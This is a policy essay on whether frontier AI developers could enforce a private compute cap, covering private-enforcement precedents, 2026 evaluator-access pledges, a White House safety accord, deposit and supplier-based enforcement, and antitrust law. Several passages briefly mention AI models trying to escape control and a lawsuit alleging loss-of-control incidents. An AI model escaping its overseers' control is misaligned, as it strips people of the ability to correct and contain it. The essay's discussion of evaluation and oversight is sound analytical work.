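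Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of New York diamond dealers describes a private enforcement system in a modern city. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take disputes to its arbitrators. If a dealer ignored a ruling, the club could suspend or expel him, and diamond exchanges around the world displayed his picture. Since dealers often handed over valuable stones on a verbal promise, few would do business with someone who had ignored a ruling. A dealer who won could also ask a public court to enforce the award, though the threat of disgrace usually made this unnecessary.

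In *Order Without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson tested Coase's example of stray cattle against the behaviour of ranchers in Shasta County, California, and found a looser kind of order. The law on trespassing cattle, which many of them misunderstood, hardly affected how they settled disputes. They kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, gossiped about neighbours who took advantage, and occasionally threatened to harm the animals. But when a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was usually a stranger, and people were much more likely to turn to insurers and the law.

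Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the closest parallel to a cap. A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements of this kind usually had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. It also helped if governments respected the users' right to make their own rules.

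| Group | What a cheat could lose | Who suffered from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Work from every merchant in the group | The merchant who had hired him |
| Merchants in the law-merchant model | Future trading partners | His current partner |
| Diamond dealers | Access to the trade worldwide | Another dealer |
| Shasta County ranchers | His neighbours' goodwill, sometimes an animal | A neighbour |
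| Törbel villagers | Money, through fines | The other villagers |

Avinash Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) examines how large such a group can become. In his model, people live around a circle. Trade with distant partners is more profitable, but news of cheating travels less reliably over longer distances. If the world is small enough, everyone can be honest. As it grows, only close neighbours stay honest with each other, and eventually outside enforcement becomes worth paying for. Communities of intermediate size do worst, because they are too big to rely on gossip and too small to pay for courts. Five frontier developers are a very small world by this standard, so if their agreements fail, their number is probably not the reason.

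*What Is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, describes a seller who can survive a boycott by one buyer but not by two. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, so to punish it together they need a shared institution that classifies conduct as acceptable or not. They do not need police, because they can carry out the punishment themselves. For a compute agreement, an auditor that all the developers trusted could serve as that institution by announcing that Brindle had exceeded its limit. The other developers would then need a punishment that hurt Brindle more than it hurt them.

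### Rules that protect outsiders

In all five cases, the victim of a breach was a member of the group or was dealing with one. Victims knew they had lost something, and they could complain to people who might be the next victims. Compute permits and safety credits, by contrast, mainly protect people who take no part in the market.

Suppose Brindle sells Marlow 100 permits for $100 million and then secretly does the computing those permits would have covered. Marlow has received valid permits, so it has no complaint as a buyer. Strangers bear the risk from the extra 10²⁶ FLOP of training and probably never learn about it.

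Marlow has a complaint as a competitor, because Brindle is getting ahead of it. Developers therefore have more reason to report each other for secret training than for selling worthless safety credits, which save the buyer money. But rivalry protects outsiders only while the developers' interests conflict. If strict auditing costs each developer $50 million a year, they can all gain by hiring a more lenient auditor.

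The European car industry shows that companies can cooperate successfully in ways that harm the public. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts how several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Their agreement protected each carmaker from rivals with cleaner cars but exposed everyone else to more pollution.

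### The Chicago Climate Exchange

The Chicago Climate Exchange is the most useful precedent for a private compute cap, because it ran a voluntary carbon market whose rules protected outsiders. The economist Richard Sandor founded it, and trading began in 2003. Companies that joined signed binding contracts to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. They had to be 4 percent below their 1998 to 2001 average by 2006, and members that continued into a second phase had to be 6 percent below their baseline by 2010. Members that cut more than required could sell their surplus permits, and those that fell short had to buy permits or a limited number of offsets.

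The exchange began with about a dozen members and grew to more than 400, including Ford, DuPont and the city of Chicago. The private body that regulates American stockbrokers audited members' emissions. A private organisation was thus able to define a permit, check emissions and keep a register, with courts available to enforce its contracts.

The exchange claimed total reductions of about 700 million tonnes, mostly from its members' own cuts and the rest from offsets. It is hard to know how much of this the exchange caused. Companies that already expected their emissions to fall had the most reason to join, since they could meet the target cheaply and might have permits to sell.

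The price of a permit rose above $7 a tonne in mid-2008 and fell to between 5 and 10 cents by late 2010. At 5 cents, a company that cut an extra 10,000 tonnes could earn $500 by selling the permits. The exchange's new owner, Intercontinental Exchange, ended the cap-and-trade programme that year.

Many buyers had hoped that Congress would create a national carbon market and give them some credit for acting early. The Senate abandoned its climate bill in July 2010, which removed the main reason to stay in the exchange. But permits had already lost most of their value before the House of Representatives passed its own version in June 2009, so the Senate's decision cannot explain the whole collapse. The recession had reduced emissions, and members held far more permits than they needed. The exchange could have tightened the cap, but companies that objected could decline to sign up for the next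 phase.

Developers might likewise join a voluntary compute market to influence a future law or prepare for it. The price of permits would then depend partly on what they expected the state to do. A cap would also cost developers much more than it cost the exchange's members. A modest target could allow for a company's expected emissions, but frontier developers expect their computing to grow quickly.

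### Safety that customers pay for

Developers might invest in safety without any agreement if their customers wanted it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each business loses reputation or faces regulatory penalties when its own chatbot causes an accident. A business can reduce these accidents by paying for extra safety training, and the provider can do the same for all its customers at once.

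An agency's cost for each unit it produces is

a + b / Nᵝ

Here N is the total amount of safety training, including the provider's share, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The penalty for imperfect training is *b*, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If A measures how much an agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of training, an agency that is paying for some training of its own will choose enough to reach

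N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1 and bA/λ = 100, the agency wants a total of 10 units. If the provider supplies 6, the agency adds 4. If the penalty quadruples, the agency wants a total of 20 units.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider, however, may spend too little. Suppose a $6 million improvement would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it gets $5 million and does not make the improvement, even though the agencies would gladly pay for it together. Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each piece of text, because charging by the piece discourages customers from using the model.

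The results support self-regulation for accidents that a customer notices and pays for. A travel agency would pay to stop its chatbot from misleading travellers, but not to prevent a disaster for which nobody could hold it responsible. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes a single provider with identical customers. The model also includes a state, because some of the agencies' losses are regulatory penalties. Tsoy assumes that legal minimum standards are perfectly enforced, and finds that they never reduce total safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market.

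### The pledges of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer loses more by pausing when its rivals keep going, so the repeated-game condition would predict this change for a promise that no other developer had matched.

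One promise that developers did match came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, privileged legal information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need permission to publish.

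OpenAI's programme began a month later and gave outsiders less freedom. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to escape control. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests.

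Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

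Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He compared Goodfire's role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. But the terms let Apollo explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions limit its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow review as a complete one.

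Outsiders could see within days that OpenAI had promised more than it delivered, but the pledge carried no penalty. Anthropic could have retaliated by reducing METR's access, but this would have made Anthropic less accountable and done OpenAI little harm. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters had reported that both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

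The federal government tried to strengthen these promises without making them law. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, soon complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord in an article about who would audit the auditors.

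Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates for some of the commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from using computer systems in unexpected ways |
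| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The four deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but a company could meet them all with a weak auditor and low standards. None of the deadlines limits how much computing power a company uses.

It is also unclear how voluntary this activity was. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in the week OpenAI named its evaluators, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Developers facing lawsuits and possible legislation have a reason to look responsible, and they might do less if that pressure eased.

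### Deposits, exclusion and cutting off supplies

Developers could make their promises more credible by putting money at risk. In the earlier example, a developer with a δ of 0.4 would cheat, because cheating is worth 5.67 to it and cooperating only 5. If it would also lose a deposit of 1.67 in the next period, it would have no reason to cheat, because that loss is worth 0.4 × 1.67, or 0.67, which offsets the gain from cheating. The deposit would have to be larger if auditors might miss the breach. For Brindle's 400 missing permits, it would have to match the $2 billion fine that a 20 percent chance of detection requires.

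An escrow company could hold the money and pay it out when an arbitrator found a breach. But Brindle might sue to get it back. American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach of contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and treat anything much larger as an invalid penalty. The other developers might lose very little from Brindle's extra training, since most of the expected harm would fall on people outside the contract. A $2 billion payment would then be hard to defend as compensation. Developers could try to avoid this by choosing a foreign arbitrator or a different form of contract, but they would still need courts somewhere to uphold the arrangement.

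Expulsion from an industry body would hurt Brindle less than expulsion from the Diamond Dealers Club hurts a dealer, who needs other dealers to buy and sell stones. Brindle might lose shared safety research and some of its reputation, but it would keep its models and customers.

Chip manufacturers and cloud companies have much more power over a developer. A cloud provider could stop Brindle's run immediately, and a chipmaker could refuse to supply the next one. Suppliers already impose some conditions on their customers. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress was then considering stricter export controls and preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive, so the announcement is evidence that suppliers can enforce conditions, but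 not that they would do so without government pressure.

A chipmaker that refused to sell to Brindle would lose $8.7 billion in sales (290,000 chips at $30,000 each). Some cloud companies also own part of the developers they would have to punish. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Each might be reluctant to cut off its own partner, even if it would happily cut off the other's.

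A cut-off also works badly against a developer that already owns its chips. The manufacturer could withhold repairs and software updates, but Brindle could probably finish a 100-day run without them.

### When a private cap becomes a cartel

Economists use the same repeated-game condition to explain cartels, in which companies agree to produce less to charge more. A private compute cap would closely resemble a cartel. Suppose the developers' cap reduced the amount of AI they sold by 20 percent and prices rose by 30 percent. Their revenue would increase by 4 percent while their costs fell, so their profits would rise even if the cap made nobody safer.

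Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such arrangements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares their good and bad effects on competition.

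Felstead applies this distinction to four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause certain work when a model showed dangerous capabilities:

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, so each decides alone | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
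| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose warning about one model stops work at all of them | Still present, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None |

A private cap with tradable permits would most resemble the pausing agreement. It might look worse, because it would set a maximum for the whole industry and give each member a quota, as cartels often do.

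A safety motive might not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept a defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended an agreement by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

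An agreement's wording and structure could make some difference. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise by companies to slow development jointly with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend, but it would not support a market in permits because it does not cap anything.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would see a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, as Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks that the developers have damaged their case by talking about slowing down. Lawrence's argument is reasonable, because a catastrophe could reduce output, but the developers would have to persuade a court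 that their cap made one less likely.

Federal officials, states and private companies can all sue the developers, and a private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses. If a cap cost customers $1 billion in higher prices, the developers could owe $3 billion.

### Proposals for an antitrust exemption

Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and he included limits on training compute among the measures developers might coordinate. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

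OpenAI had said in September that it saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions are compatible if the talks covered only safety methods and information, because such talks are much easier to defend than an agreement to produce less.

Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan and the former Justice Department official Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for special treatment, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Ferguson's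 suspicion has some basis, because a cap that gave permits to established developers could keep newcomers out.

The proposal that had advanced furthest would not permit a compute cap. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff drafted a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says that the exemption became part of the annual defence bill. Under such a law, Brindle could warn Marlow about a dangerous fault, but an agreement between them to train less would still carry legal risk.

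Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes going further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already gives joint research projects rule-of-reason review and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, but it does not protect agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests allowing such restrictions if they demonstrably reduce a specific risk, under a transparent process with time limits and review. They would respond to triggers such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, so a permanent cap on compute might not qualify.

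Regulators could also act without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began work on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. A favourable answer would indicate how the department was likely to treat the plan, but would not stop a customer from suing.

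Even a broad exemption for developers might leave out chipmakers and cloud providers, the companies best able to punish a developer that cheats. They would probably need their own exemption before they could agree to serve only permit holders, and Congress would have to decide whether they could cut off a developer that had never agreed to the cap.
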